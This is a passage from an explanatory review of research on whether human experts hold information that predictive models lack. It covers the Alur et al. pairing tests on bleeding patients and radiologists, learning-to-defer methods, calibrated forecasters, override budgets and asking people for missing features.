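Imperfect matches are a more serious problem because they can produce false positives. If one patient in a pair has slightly lower haemoglobin, she is slightly more likely both to be admitted and to have an event. Swapping the decisions then tends to add errors even if the physician looked only at the chart. In a simulation with 500 cases and three continuous inputs, the expert used only X. When the researchers paired every case, however poor the match, the test falsely detected extra information every time. A tester should therefore use only the closest pairs and report how close they are.

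Close pairs are very rare when a model has hundreds of inputs. One alternative is to train a model on X and another on X and Ŷ, then compare their predictions for new patients. This doesn't yield such a simple p-value, and it can mislead if the first model makes poor use of X, because the physician's decision may then convey information that was already in the chart.

### Less accurate and still informative

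The same physicians look poor when we score their decisions as predictions. Alur and colleagues compared them with rules that admit everyone above a certain Glasgow-Blatchford Score:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients with an event who are admitted | Patients without an event who are sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
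| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The gap in accuracy between the physicians (0.55) and the score (0.79) exaggerates the physicians' weakness. Accuracy treats a missed bleed and a needless admission as equally bad, and a physician who admits a patient with a 10% risk isn't predicting an event. The cut-off of 7, which gave the highest accuracy, would send home about 400 of the roughly 1,500 patients who had an event, while the physicians sent home about 15. A rule that follows guidelines and sends home only patients who score 0 or 1 catches nearly as many events as the physicians did and admits fewer people needlessly, so the score is at least competitive even by a standard that a hospital would accept.

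A simulation in the 2023 paper shows that an expert can predict less accurately than a model and still have information it lacks. The outcome is the sum of X, U and random noise. The model captures X exactly but has no access to U. The expert registers only whether X and U are each above or below zero, and she adds random errors of her own. Her mean squared error is 2.67, compared with 1.33 for the model, and the best possible rescaling of her predictions only reduces it to 1.92. Yet the pairing test detected her use of U in 94% of the simulated datasets. She uses X poorly but adds some information about U, much as a physician might read the chart carelessly but notice pallor that the model has no data on.

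### Groups that no model can sort further

The pairing test gives one answer for all patients together. To find out which patients benefit from a physician's judgment, we need groups large enough to study but uniform enough that a model can't explain the differences within them. The 2024 work defines these with a covariance, which is zero if two quantities don't rise and fall together. Choose a class F of models that one could realistically deploy. A set S of cases is indistinguishable, up to a tolerance α, if every model f in F satisfies

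|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Patients in an indistinguishable group may have different records, but no model in the class can use the differences to predict who will have an event. If F contains only the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, each score forms a group. If F contains every possible function of the nine inputs, the groups are again the 669 tiny ones. For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose a class between these extremes, regression trees that sort each patient using at most three questions in a row, such as whether haemoglobin is low and then whether the patient fainted. The trees could use the nine inputs and the score itself.

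To form the groups, an algorithm starts with a rough prediction for every patient and sorts the patients into ten-percentage-point bands of predicted risk. It searches each band for a tree that predicts noticeably better than the current predictions, corrects the predictions, and sorts the patients again, repeating these steps until it finds no such tree. Bands with fewer than 50 patients don't trigger a correction. The procedure produced seven groups.

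The next step is to regress outcomes on human judgment separately within each group. When the judgment is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a physician admits a patient, the predictions are the event rates among the patients admitted and among those sent home. If the two rates are the same, the physician's decision gets no weight in that group.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove how much this must gain. With γ and β as the intercept and slope of the regression in group k, every model f in the class satisfies

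E_k[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

Regressing the outcome Y on the human's judgment Ŷ reduces squared error, relative to any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, minus 2α. If no model's predictions covary with the outcome by more than α, then no model can beat predicting the group's average outcome by more than 2α. Regressing on Ŷ improves on that average by exactly Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most one quarter, so this improvement is at least four times the squared covariance.

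The 1,000 patients with identical recorded values form an indistinguishable group with α = 0, because every model gives them all the same prediction. If a physician admits only the 250 pale patients, the covariance between her decision and the outcome is the share she admits times the difference between the admitted patients' event rate and the overall rate, or 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.075. The guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.075² = 0.0225. The actual gain is 0.075² / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.03, which is pallor's full marginal value. The guarantee is lower because it uses the largest possible variance of the admission decision, which occurs when a physician admits half the patients.

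The regression also corrects judgments that are too extreme. For the physician who put pale patients at 90%, it maps her 90% to 50%, and the error falls from 0.17 to 0.13. The theorem therefore describes what an analyst can extract from someone's judgment, and a hospital that lets her decide may not get the gain.

Even a tolerance of α = 0.01 would make the 2α term 0.02, which would cancel almost all of the guaranteed 0.0225. Under a companion theorem for models that give yes-or-no answers, the covariance within a group cannot exceed √(α/2) if some model in the class accounts for everything that the human's judgment reveals about the outcome. With α = 0.01 that limit is 0.071, and the covariance for pallor, 0.075, is only slightly above it. Testers usually can't confirm the value of α in real data, so they use the theory to choose the groups and then check the human's judgments directly on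 new cases.

### Seven groups of bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues ran this check on the 724 patients they had set aside. Physicians' decisions were still correlated with adverse events within the groups, and they added the most information in one group. In the highest-risk group, where predicted risk was at least 90%, physicians admitted everyone, so their decisions could not distinguish between patients.

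Predictions that used only each group's average had a mean squared error of 0.1442. Adding the physicians' decisions reduced it to 0.1362, but the 95% confidence intervals (0.1278 to 0.1609 and 0.1211 to 0.1541) mostly overlap, and the researchers report no significant improvement. Because both figures come from the same patients, comparing errors patient by patient would detect a difference more easily than comparing the two intervals. Even so, the evidence that physicians know something extra is much stronger than the evidence that this knowledge improves predictions for the average patient.

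A hospital can also use the groups to compare policies for when to rely on physicians. For each of the seven groups, it could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician, which gives 2,187 possible policies. One policy admits everyone in the highest-risk group and leaves the rest to physicians. It automates 7.6% of decisions and gives the same results as having physicians decide every case, because they would have admitted everyone in that group.

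Another policy consults physicians only in the group where they add the most, and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of the patients who have an event and 53.6% of those who don't, while the physicians admit 99.7% and 77.0%. Among the 724 patients, the policy would miss roughly seven more events than the physicians and make roughly 100 fewer needless admissions. The researchers warn that it may be unsuitable for real patients, because under guidelines an automatic rule should catch at least 99% of events. They also evaluated all 2,187 policies on the same 724 patients, so a policy chosen for its good results there would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

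### Radiologists, X-rays and photographs

The companion paper applies the method to chest X-rays and a class of only eight models, all from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 X-rays. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the truth, and three other radiologists were the experts being tested. Over the full set, these three did about as well as the models, with no significant difference.

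Grouping is easy with so few models, because cases that get the same answer from all of them are indistinguishable. All eight models called 148 of the X-rays positive, nearly 30% of the sample. The published percentages for this group fit 106 patients with atelectasis and 42 without:

| | With atelectasis, called positive (of 106) | Without atelectasis, called negative (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
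|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues measure performance by correlation with the truth. A model that gives everyone in the group the same answer has a correlation of zero, and all three radiologists did better than that. But two of them got only one more patient right than the models did, and the third got fewer right, so a clinic would gain almost nothing by replacing the models' answer with a radiologist's.

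Using the radiologist's answer as evidence could bring a larger gain. When Radiologist 1 called an X-ray in this group positive, 79% of the patients had atelectasis. When she called it negative, 49% still did, so a negative call should lower the estimate to about 50%, not to zero. Using these two rates instead of the group's average of 72% would lower the mean squared error in this sample from 0.203 to 0.187.

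The researchers found a similar pattern for two other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). They had too few cases to be sure whether it held for an enlarged heart or fluid within the lungs.

None of this extra signal can come from private features, because the radiologists and the models both saw only the X-ray. The radiologists may have read it better than these eight models. They may also have agreed with the five colleagues who set the ground-truth labels because radiologists learn the same conventions.

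The paper's other experiment does give people information the models lack. Participants looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models received only 33 features coded from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing participants were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model built from decision trees up to five questions deep. Participants' guesses still tracked success within each of the three subsets of photographs that such trees could not sort further. They may have seen something in the photographs that the 33 features leave out, although a more complex rule applied to those features could also explain part of the result.

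### What a positive result can mean

In an indistinguishable group, a positive result may come from the physician reading X better than the models do. For example, a physician who combines five items from the chart can beat every decision tree that checks only three. Repeating the test with a richer class of models helps to distinguish this explanation from the use of private features. If the physician's advantage shrinks as the models improve, at least part of it came from X.

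Exact pairs rule out this explanation, because two identical records leave nothing to read differently. But the bleeding patients were identical only on the coarse scales of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, and the physicians could see the actual haemoglobin values. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the original measurements, no two were identical. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, physicians had admitted the right patient in 36 and the wrong one in 6. The coarse scales don't seem to explain the whole result, though the test is less reliable when the matches are inexact.

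A positive result also does not show that a physician had to see the patient, because the nine inputs omit age and whether the patient takes blood thinners, both of which a physician may find in the chart. A hospital that gets a positive result should add such fields to X and test again. If the signal disappears, the hospital needs a model with more inputs. Any signal that remains is a better argument for keeping a person in the decision.

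The most serious problem in the bleeding study is that the physician's decision can affect the outcome. An urgent procedure in hospital counts as an adverse event, and only an admitted patient can have one straight away. A physician might see two identical patients with moderate ulcers, admit one and send the other home. A specialist then treats the admitted patient's ulcer, which is recorded as an event, while the other patient's ulcer heals at home and no event is recorded. The test counts this pair as a success for the physician, even though she saw no difference between the patients.

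Alur and colleagues argue that selective labels are much less of a problem here, because a specialist, not the emergency physician, decides on the procedure, and because the hospitals can see which patients return. These points help, but the specialist treats only patients who were admitted, and the hospitals have no record of patients who went to a hospital outside the system. The 42-to-2 result is too lopsided to be chance, but some of those 42 pairs may reflect what happened after admission rather than what the physician knew before it.

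A hospital can avoid much of this by asking physicians for a probability before they decide, and testing those estimates only among the patients they admit. Admitted patients all have the same opportunity for a procedure, so the outcome means the same thing for each of them. In this study the test would still cover 86% of the patients, but it would not show how well physicians judge the ones they send home.

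### What a null result can mean

A test that finds nothing may have had too few cases. In simulations by Alur and colleagues, the pairing test with 1,200 cases had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who picked the right member of a pair about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time to have the same chance of being detected.

The physician's decisions may also hide what she knows. With an admission threshold of 5%, she admits all 1,000 patients whether or not they are pale, so the covariance between her decisions and the outcomes is zero. Asking her for a probability would show that she thinks the pale patients are at higher risk. It would also make many more pairs informative, since two admitted patients can still have different estimates.

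People may also notice a private feature and use it badly. Suppose one physician admits her pale patients and sends the rest home, while a colleague with similar patients believes pallor is harmless and does the opposite. Together they admit half of the pale patients and half of the others, so a test on their pooled decisions shows no correlation, even though pallor determined every decision. Separate tests would show a positive correlation for the first physician and a negative one for the second. An analyst could use both, because the gain depends on the square of the covariance.

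The Pennsylvania parole interviewers' ratings were weak predictors, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the interviews contained no useful information or the interviewers misread what they heard. It is therefore better to record what people observe as well as what they conclude. The note "pale" is still useful even if its writer drew the wrong conclusion. Alur and colleagues extend their theorem from single judgments to any form of human feedback, such as free-text notes, provided that someone can train a well-calibrated predictor on it.

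## Deciding which cases go to the human and which to the model

One policy in the bleeding study called for consulting physicians about a single group of patients and using automatic rules for the rest. This is deferral, in which a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human. The system chooses which cases to pass on before anyone looks at the patient, so it has to judge from X alone whether U is likely to help.

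### What a review has to save

A system should defer a case if

E[human's loss | X] + c(X) < E[model's loss | X]

Here c(X) is the cost of the human's review. The human's expected loss is an average over everything she might see in patients with the same record.

Suppose a missed event counts as a loss of 5 and a needless admission as a loss of 1. Of the 1,000 patients with a score of 20%, 200 have an event, so sending them all home would give a loss of 1,000. Admitting them all gives a loss of 800, so the model admits everyone. A physician who admits only the pale patients makes 125 needless admissions and misses 75 events, for a loss of 125 + 375 = 500. That is 300 less than the model's loss, so review is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.3 per patient. Less careful physicians, who admit 200 of the pale patients and 50 of the others, reduce the loss only to 620, and review then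 has to add less than 0.18 per patient.

The system can't send only the pale patients to the physician, because all 1,000 patients have the same record. The physician has to see all of them to find the 250 who are pale.

The model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which patients to defer to the physician. Suppose another 1,000 patients have a score of 50%, and pallor separates those with a 70% risk from those with a 40% risk. At these costs, admission is right for anyone whose risk is above one in six, so the physician and the model would both admit all of them. Her review changes none of the decisions, but a rule that defers the scores closest to 50% would send her these patients first.

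The result also depends on how we weight errors. If all errors count equally, the model's best choice is to send home every patient it scored at 20%, which is correct for 800 of them. The physician who admits the pale ones is also correct for 800. A system trained to maximise accuracy would therefore not defer these patients to the physician if review carried any penalty.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

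Older methods let a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty, so the choice to abstain depended only on the classifier's own confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017) made the penalty depend on the errors of the person who takes over, and the approach became known as learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a simpler way to train such a system, which needs past cases with the inputs, the correct answer and the human's decision.

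Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network has three outputs: event, no event and defer. Each training case raises the output for the correct answer, and also raises "defer" if the human was right. Suppose that 20% of the patients with a certain record have an event and that physicians judge 90% of these patients correctly. The three outputs then settle in the proportions 20 to 80 to 90. "Defer" is the largest, so the system passes these patients to a physician. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible rule. They say the earlier method lacks this guarantee. A more general version of their training loss can count some errors as worse than others, which a hospital would need.

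The system has no data on pallor during training, so it learns only that physicians tend to be right about patients with a certain record. This is enough to choose, on average, between the physicians and the model.

Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also helps if the classifier is simple. In Mozannar and Sontag's toy example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, partly by using information the classifier lacks. A linear classifier trained on both groups fits neither well. If the deferral rule sends the larger group to the expert, the classifier can fit the smaller one. A fully flexible classifier doesn't need to specialise like this, because it already gives the best answer for each record.

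### Deferral when private features shaped the records

Mozannar and Sontag assume that the records contain the right answer for each case. Gao and Yin designed their deferral method for records of past treatment decisions, which may reflect information the model lacks. The method learns a router, which sets the probability of passing each case to a human, and a policy that chooses treatments for the remaining cases.

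The comparison is more uncertain on the model's side. The records already show how patients fare when physicians decide, including any benefit from what the physicians saw. To predict how the same patients would fare under the model's policy, an analyst has to reweight the outcomes, and private features can bias that prediction. Gao and Yin therefore apply the bound Γ, which limits how far private features can shift the odds of treatment, only to the model's side. They then choose the router and policy with the best worst-case result.

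The builder estimates how much worse the combined system could be, in the worst case, than the physicians alone and than a baseline policy, such as treating nobody. If both estimates are negative by more than a margin of error, the system is guaranteed with high probability to beat both. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many.

The guarantee holds only if the influence of private features stays within Γ and every treatment had some minimum chance of being used for every patient. Part of the margin grows with the inverse square of that minimum, so a minimum of 5% multiplies that part by 400. The guarantee also requires physicians to keep deciding as they did in the records.

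In Gao and Yin's synthetic test, a cautious policy with the same kind of bound but no humans to defer to almost never beat the simulated humans. The version with deferral beat them when Γ was close to its true value. The researchers also tested their method on the decisions of five real annotators, who had labelled sentences as scientific or not. They created the hidden information themselves by deleting the best fifth of outcomes from one group and the worst fifth from the other. Their method performed best over a wide range of Γ, but the test doesn't show how well it works with private features that people actually use.

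### Choosing what the expert receives

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and the information to fetch for that expert. Suppose a junior doctor's expected loss for some type of patient is 0.7, or 0.4 if she has the patient's old records. A specialist's expected loss is 0.5 either way. Fetching the records adds 0.05 to the total, and using either doctor's time adds 0.1. Without the records, the specialist is the better choice, with a total of 0.6 compared with the junior doctor's 0.8. With the records, the junior doctor's total falls to 0.55, so the system should fetch them and send her the case. It must choose before seeing the records, so it compares averages for patients with the same X.

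An obvious way to train such a system can pick the wrong expert. It multiplies a training loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the information. Montreuil and colleagues give a case in which one expert scores 0.10 alone and 0.90 with an expensive source, while the other scores 0.20 with or without it (lower is better). The first expert alone is the best choice, but the method can pick the second because it counts the 0.90 against the first, even though nobody would buy that source.

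Their own method avoids this error, but it improved results only slightly. Its average loss was 0.576 on a fact-checking task and 0.253 on a fraud task, compared with 0.584 and 0.258 for a direct extension of Mozannar and Sontag's approach. The experts in these tests were language models and other classifiers, so the tests didn't measure how a long chart might distract a human expert.

People can do worse with more information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the value of information as people's actual loss without it minus their loss with it. Unlike the marginal value for a perfect user, this number can be negative. If a hospital can show the information in only a fifth of cases, it should choose the fifth with the largest values and leave out any that are negative. Estimating the values requires some people to judge each case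 with the information and others to judge it without, so the resulting rule suits an average user.

In two user studies, this rule did as well as or better than letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task. Further analysis suggested that participants followed a model's prediction less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

### When no division can help

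Deferral can't beat both the human and the model if one of them is better on every kind of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into regimes, within which the human and the model each have a constant expected loss. They prove the result for any way of combining the two whose expected loss in each regime lies between the human's and the model's. Deferral meets this condition because one party decides each case.

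Let pᵢ be the share of cases in regime i, aᵢ the model's loss, hᵢ the human's loss and wᵢ the weight on the human, which is 1 if the system always defers and 0 if it never does. The combination has a lower average loss than the model if

Σ pᵢ wᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ) > 0

A constant weight can't produce complementarity, because it only averages the human's and the model's losses. The human therefore has to get more weight in the cases where she is better.

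Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who misjudge the severity of a disease by 0.75 grades on average and a model that misjudges it by 0.50. In half of the cases, the doctors are off by 1.15 and the model by 0.20. In the other half, the doctors are off by 0.35 and the model by 0.80. If the doctors' judgment gets a weight of 25% in the first half and 75% in the second, the average error is 0.45, lower than either the doctors' or the model's alone. Perfect deferral, which leaves each half to whichever is more accurate, would reduce it to 0.275. In another of their examples, with the same two averages, the doctors get the most weight where they are weakest, and the combined error rises to 0.79.

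A deferral system can only assign patients to the physician or the model based on differences that appear in X. The physician may be far better than the model on pale patients, but if X doesn't include paleness, the system can only consider her average performance across all patients with the same record.

The condition that the combined loss lies between the two parties' losses excludes cases in which they pool their evidence. In the rare-disease example, treatment made sense only with both flags, so passing the case to either party alone would lose the benefit of combining them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a similar case, in which the system has the vital signs and the expert has the patient's oral history. A model that receives both does better there than even the best deferral rule, which is a reason to combine the two sources in one prediction.

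### Two calibrated forecasters

A hospital might hope to avoid training a rule by asking the physician and the model for probabilities and following whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this can fail even if both are calibrated. Here is an invented example with 100 patients:

| Model's forecast | Physician's forecast | Patients | Adverse events |
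|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | 60 |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 10 |

The model is calibrated, since 60 of the 75 patients it puts at 80% have an event, as do 10 of the 25 it puts at 40%. The physician is calibrated too, with the same counts. If each predicts an event whenever the forecast is above 50%, each is correct for 75 of the 100 patients. When they disagree, the 80% forecast is the more confident one, but none of these patients has an event. Following the more confident forecast therefore gives only 60 correct predictions, and so does averaging the two.

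Someone with this table could get all 100 right by predicting an event when the forecasts agree and no event when they differ. But no one could work out this pattern from the two forecasts alone, and it could be the reverse in another hospital. Knowing that a forecaster is calibrated isn't enough to determine how often it is right when the other one disagrees.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the worse of the two in some situation. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a simple average may still work well in a particular clinic. It does not apply to learning to defer, because that method trains on data that show how the human's decisions and the outcomes vary together.

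The theorem has an exception for certainty. If a calibrated forecaster gives exactly 0% or 100%, she is always right, so it is safe to follow her whatever the other forecaster predicts, but a forecast of 95% is not enough. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors, as in Meehl's case of the broken leg. But a physician's feeling of certainty isn't enough to meet their condition, because people who feel certain are sometimes wrong.

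### Free and limited overrides

A human who can override the model can respond to an individual patient's private features rather than their average across similar records, but only if she looks at the patient. Suppose that each review costs 0.1 and that the hospital has three groups of 1,000 patients. Two are the groups scored 20% and 50%, as before. The third is scored 2%, and the model sends everyone in it home, missing 20 events at a cost of 100. Five of those 20 patients look so ill that any physician would recognize the danger.

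| Arrangement | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Model defers the patients scored 20% | 1,100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Physician sees everyone and may override | 1,075 | 300 | 1,375 |
| Same, with at most 100 overrides | 1,337 | 300 | 1,637 |

Deferral has the lowest total because it saves 2,000 reviews, but it misses the five patients who are obviously ill. Finding them would reduce the total by 25, but reviewing the whole group would add 100. If the physician sees every patient anyway, as in most emergency rooms, review adds nothing to the total and the free right to override is best. A hospital can also combine the two. If a discharge nurse can stop the five patients on their way out, deferral's total falls to 1,175.

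These figures assume that the physician overrides only when she should. Suppose she also sends home 200 of the patients who were scored 50% but have a 40% risk. Each of these overrides adds 1.4 to the expected cost, or 280 in all, which nearly cancels the benefit of her good ones. Evidence from systems in use is needed to show how people use this freedom in practice.

A system also has difficulty learning how to advise someone who makes the final decision. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies a machine that makes recommendations to a person with private information. The machine can't work out what she would have done after a different recommendation, so in the worst case it has to try each of its possible advice policies. The unavoidable loss from learning then grows with the square root of the number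 of policies. If the two shared their information and understood each other's decision rules, the loss would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 policies to 1,000 multiplies the loss by 10 in the first case and by about 1.7 in the second.

Learning which cases to defer is easier if people decide the deferred cases without advice. The system then has only two options, deciding a case itself or deferring it, and each deferred case is evidence about every rule that would have deferred it.

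A limit on overrides reduces the damage from bad ones. With at most 100 overrides, the physician in the example could add no more than 140 by wrongly sending home patients with a 40% risk. But the limit also prevents most of the good overrides, as the last row of the table shows. Many workplaces have such limits even if nobody set them, because there are only so many beds or housing places, and managers tolerate only so many exceptions.

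Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. Most earlier research treated each override as a separate choice, but using one today means having one fewer tomorrow. Let V(τ, k) be the best expected total with τ periods and k overrides left. A caseworker should override if the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

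When two patients remain and the physician has one override left, the value of saving it is the average gain from having it for the last patient. Among the patients scored 20%, sending home someone who isn't pale gains 0.4, and three quarters of the patients aren't pale, so the average is 0.3. The physician should therefore use her override on the first patient who isn't pale, because 0.4 is more than she can expect to gain by waiting. If most overrides gained 0.1 and a few gained far more, with the same average of 0.3, she should save her override for a larger gain.

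Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, the best override rate depends on the shape of the gains and not on their size. If every gain doubles, the threshold for overriding doubles too, so the best rate stays the same. A manager therefore can't tell from the override rate alone how much the overrides help.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis and inferred the default rule from past assignments. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently left it and freed places. They also overrode more on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The model predicts more overrides early on when gains are fairly uniform, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

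### How deferral fails

A deferral rule may send people cases where their extra information makes no difference. For example, a physician may admit every patient the model scored at 50% when the model would have admitted them all too. A hospital can detect this by recording the model's decision for every deferred case and comparing it with the physician's. If the decisions rarely differ, or if the physician's changes don't reduce losses, the reviews are wasted. Reviews can also become unnecessary after a model update. If physicians did better than the old model only because they read the chart better, there is no reason to defer to them once the model reads it equally well.

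Errors on the cases the model keeps are harder to detect. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes settings in which the system learns how every option would have turned out from those in which it sees only the result of the option it chose. In intermediate settings, the outcome always becomes known, but the system gets the expert's answer only if it pays for it. The system can then always measure its own loss, but it can measure the expert's only on deferred cases.

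As a result, the system corrects its estimate of the physician's skill when the estimate is too high, but not when it is too low. If it overrates her on some type of patient, it sends those patients to her and soon records her errors. If it underrates her, perhaps because she was unlucky with the first few, it handles them all itself and gets no evidence that would change the estimate. Even if she later learns to recognise a new warning sign, the system will go on using her old record.

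*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns from this kind of feedback, which arrives late and only for deferred cases. The system's experts also have limited capacity, so the penalty for deferring a case depends on how busy they are. When other patients are waiting, a review that carries a penalty of 0.1 on a quiet morning may carry one larger than the 0.3 it saves.

One remedy is to send the human a small random share of the cases that the model would keep, and to record what she would do if left alone. In the example, reviewing 2% of the 2,000 patients whom the model keeps would cost only 4. But that yields just 40 cases, and the pairing test needed many hundreds, so the evidence would accumulate slowly.

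Recording intended decisions also isn't enough when the labels are selective. If the model admits every patient scored 50%, the hospital has to let the physician actually decide some of these cases to learn whether she would have been right to send some of the patients home.

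## Getting the human's information into the prediction

A deferral rule assigns each case to either the physician or the model, so much of the other's information goes unused. A single prediction based on their combined information would use both. To get one, a hospital can have someone enter the missing fact, record what the physician intends to do, let the physician and the model exchange forecasts, or install a model that questions the patient and processes notes, images and audio. These methods require different work from people and lose different information.

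### Entering the missing feature

The most direct way to use pallor is to add a question about it to the form. If the physician answers yes, the model's estimate rises from 20% to 50%, and if she answers no, it falls to 10%. She doesn't need to know how much pallor matters, because the model sets the weight from past outcomes.

Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions*, call this human feature integration. Their intended users have no training and are usually the people the predictions are about. In one of their invented cases, a transgender man who takes testosterone comes to an emergency room. A model flags him as at risk of a future cardiac event, largely because his record lists him as female and his haemoglobin is high for a woman. Testosterone can raise haemoglobin, but the emergency data don't include his treatment,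 and he hasn't mentioned it because he doesn't know it matters. An explanation of the score wouldn't help him correct it, but he could easily answer a question from the system about whether he takes testosterone.

Their toy case shows why the fact itself has to reach the model, not just the user's verdict. In a version with numbers, the model has X, the user has U, and the right answer is yes whenever U is greater than X. The model's best rule on its own is to answer yes when X is above zero, and the user's is to answer yes when U is above zero. Each rule gets most cases right. But if X is 3 and U is 2, both rules give yes and the right answer is no. If X is −3 and U is −2, both give no and the right answer is yes. Because the two verdicts agree in these cases, requiring both to be yes, accepting either one, or averaging them still gives the wrong answer. A model that has both numbers can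 get the right answer by comparing them.

Most people don't want to answer a hundred questions, so the system has to choose a few for each person. Lage and colleagues' method uses X to predict the likely answers to each possible question, then works out what the model would predict after each answer. It asks the question that would leave the least uncertainty on average, and repeats this until it reaches a limit, such as ten questions. For features it hasn't asked about, it averages over the likely answers.

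They measure uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the outcome is certain. A risk score of 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Asking about pallor would leave 0.60 bits on average, while a question whose answers would only move the risk to 22% or 18% would leave almost 0.72. The system would therefore ask about pallor first.

If the model has the right probability for every combination of X and U, no other way of combining X and U can predict better. In the pallor example, the model gets pallor's full marginal value. However, the method may not choose the best questions, because it picks them one at a time and can miss two questions that are useless separately but determine the outcome together.

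Lage and colleagues tested the method on predicting a recipe's cuisine from its ingredients and a bird's type from its attributes. They gave the model some of the features, such as ingredients with one-word names, and treated the rest as known only to a human. Adding all the human's features raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) by 0.18 for recipes and 0.26 for birds. Asking ten questions achieved at least half of each gain. For recipes, choosing questions individually gave a score of 0.30 after ten questions, compared with 0.26 for a fixed list.

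These results show that a few well-chosen facts can improve a prediction a lot, but the answers came from the dataset rather than from people, so they were always available. The method also beat two simpler ways of choosing questions, which Lage and colleagues take as evidence that software may choose better than users would. But both of those were also software, so the comparison doesn't show which facts a patient would volunteer.

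To learn how much pallor matters, the hospital needs records of pallor together with outcomes. Estimating the event rate among pale patients to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 pale patients. Only a quarter are pale, so staff have to record the colour of about 400 patients with that one score. Lage and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the human features are available during training, and they suggest crowdsourcing or clinical trials as sources. Selection and treatment can still distort the outcomes in such a sample, as they can in any hospital record.

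People also have to mean the same thing by "pale". Suppose the staff in the sample called a quarter of patients pale and a new physician calls half of them pale. Her 500 pale patients then include 250 with an event rate of 50% and 250 with a rate of 10%. The model estimates 50% for all 500, but their true rate is 30%.

A physician who wants a bed for her patient may also learn which answer raises the score. Lage and colleagues consider this problem in a second invented case, in which a child-protection model flags a family because of a child's aggressive outbursts. The outbursts come from a psychiatric disorder, and the child needs treatment more than the family needs an investigation. The parents have an obvious reason to blame a disorder, but they can produce the diagnosis. A system that asks for verifiable facts depends less on trust. It still can't use a fact that nobody foresaw, such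 as a broken leg when the model is predicting whether someone will go to the cinema.

### The intended decision as an input

A physician can enter the decision she would make without the model's advice, and the model can use it as another input. That decision can carry information about the patient's pallor even if no one asks her about pallor. CONCERN instead infers nurses' worries from the way they chart.

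The idea goes back to a 2015 example by the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises. A casino has two slot machines, and two hidden facts determine both which machine a player is drawn to and how often each machine pays. To use simpler odds than theirs, suppose a player wins 10% of the time on the machine she is drawn to and 50% of the time on the other, and half the players are drawn to each. A researcher who assigns players to machines at random finds that each machine pays 30% of the time and concludes that the choice doesn't matter. But players who follow their inclination win only 10% of the time, while a player who notices which machine she wants and plays the other wins 50% of the time.

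Her inclination is informative because the facts that produced it also affect the payout. A standard learning algorithm that compares only the machines' average payouts can't use it, however long it plays. The 2015 remedy is to estimate the average payout separately for each pair of inclination and machine, then choose the machine with the highest estimate for her current inclination.

In medicine, suppose a group of patients have identical records, and half of them have a private feature that changes what treatment does:

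| | Recover with treatment | Recover without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the feature | 90% | 50% |
| Patients without it | 40% | 80% |

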